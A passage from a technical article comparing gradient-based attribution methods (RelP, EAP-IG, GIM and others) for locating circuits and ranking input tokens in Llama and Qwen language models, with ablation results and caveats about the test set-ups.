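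Low agreement doesn't show which method is wrong, so Li and Subramani also set each circuit's activations to zero. To calculate necessity, they take the accuracy lost this way, subtract the accuracy lost by removing a random set of the same size and composition, and divide by the original accuracy.

| Units | RelP | EAP-IG |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and MLP blocks | 0.11 | 0.56 |
| Single neurons | 0.50 | 0.49 |

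RelP's component circuits were thus hardly more necessary than random ones, although its neuron circuits did as well as EAP-IG's. Replacing activations with averages instead of zeros gave similar results.

The component comparison may exaggerate EAP-IG's lead. In Llama-3.2-3B, EAP-IG placed nearly all 28 MLP blocks in the top tenth of components for addition problems. That left almost none for the random set, so it couldn't match the circuit's composition. Removing every MLP block would also hurt performance on most tasks, and Li and Subramani found that removing another task's EAP-IG component circuit reduced accuracy nearly as much as removing the task's own.

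Two details of the set-up may also have hurt RelP. Its gradient came from the altered prompt, so the scores estimated how much a component could restore the correct answer, but the test measured how much removing the component damages that answer. The study also froze attention weights, so components got no credit for changing where later heads attend. Neither explanation has been tested yet.

### From components back to tokens

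A token's embedding is an activation, so AtP and RelP can also score tokens. But when "reports" replaces "report", all other embeddings stay the same, so $n(x') - n(x)$ is zero for each of them, and AtP, RelP and activation patching all give those tokens a score of zero. Prompt pairs like those in the indirect object experiment therefore can't test how a method ranks the words that both prompts share.

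Even if the correlation is high over the whole residual stream, it may also be lower at the embeddings. A gradient at the embeddings passes through all of the model's operations, so errors can build up more than in a gradient at a late layer, which passes through only a few.

More direct evidence comes from the tests of GIM on input tokens. These measured how much the prediction changed when the highest-ranked tokens were missing (higher is better) and when only those tokens remained (lower is better). For yes-or-no questions about a passage, Llama-3.2-1B gave these results:

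| Method | Top tokens missing | Only top tokens kept |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient×Input | 0.18 | 0.71 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.20 | 0.43 |
| AttnLRP | 0.66 | 0.25 |
| GIM | 0.69 | 0.22 |

*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* also reports results with each of GIM's changes removed. On Llama-3.2-1B, restoring the ordinary gradient for normalisation lowered the first score by 0.07 to 0.34 across six datasets. Restoring the ordinary softmax gradient lowered it by 0.01 to 0.04, and on Qwen-2.5-1.5B it raised the score on five of the six. The correction for self-repair therefore contributed little to these token rankings, while freezing the normalisation divisor, which RelP and both LRP variants also do, contributed much more.
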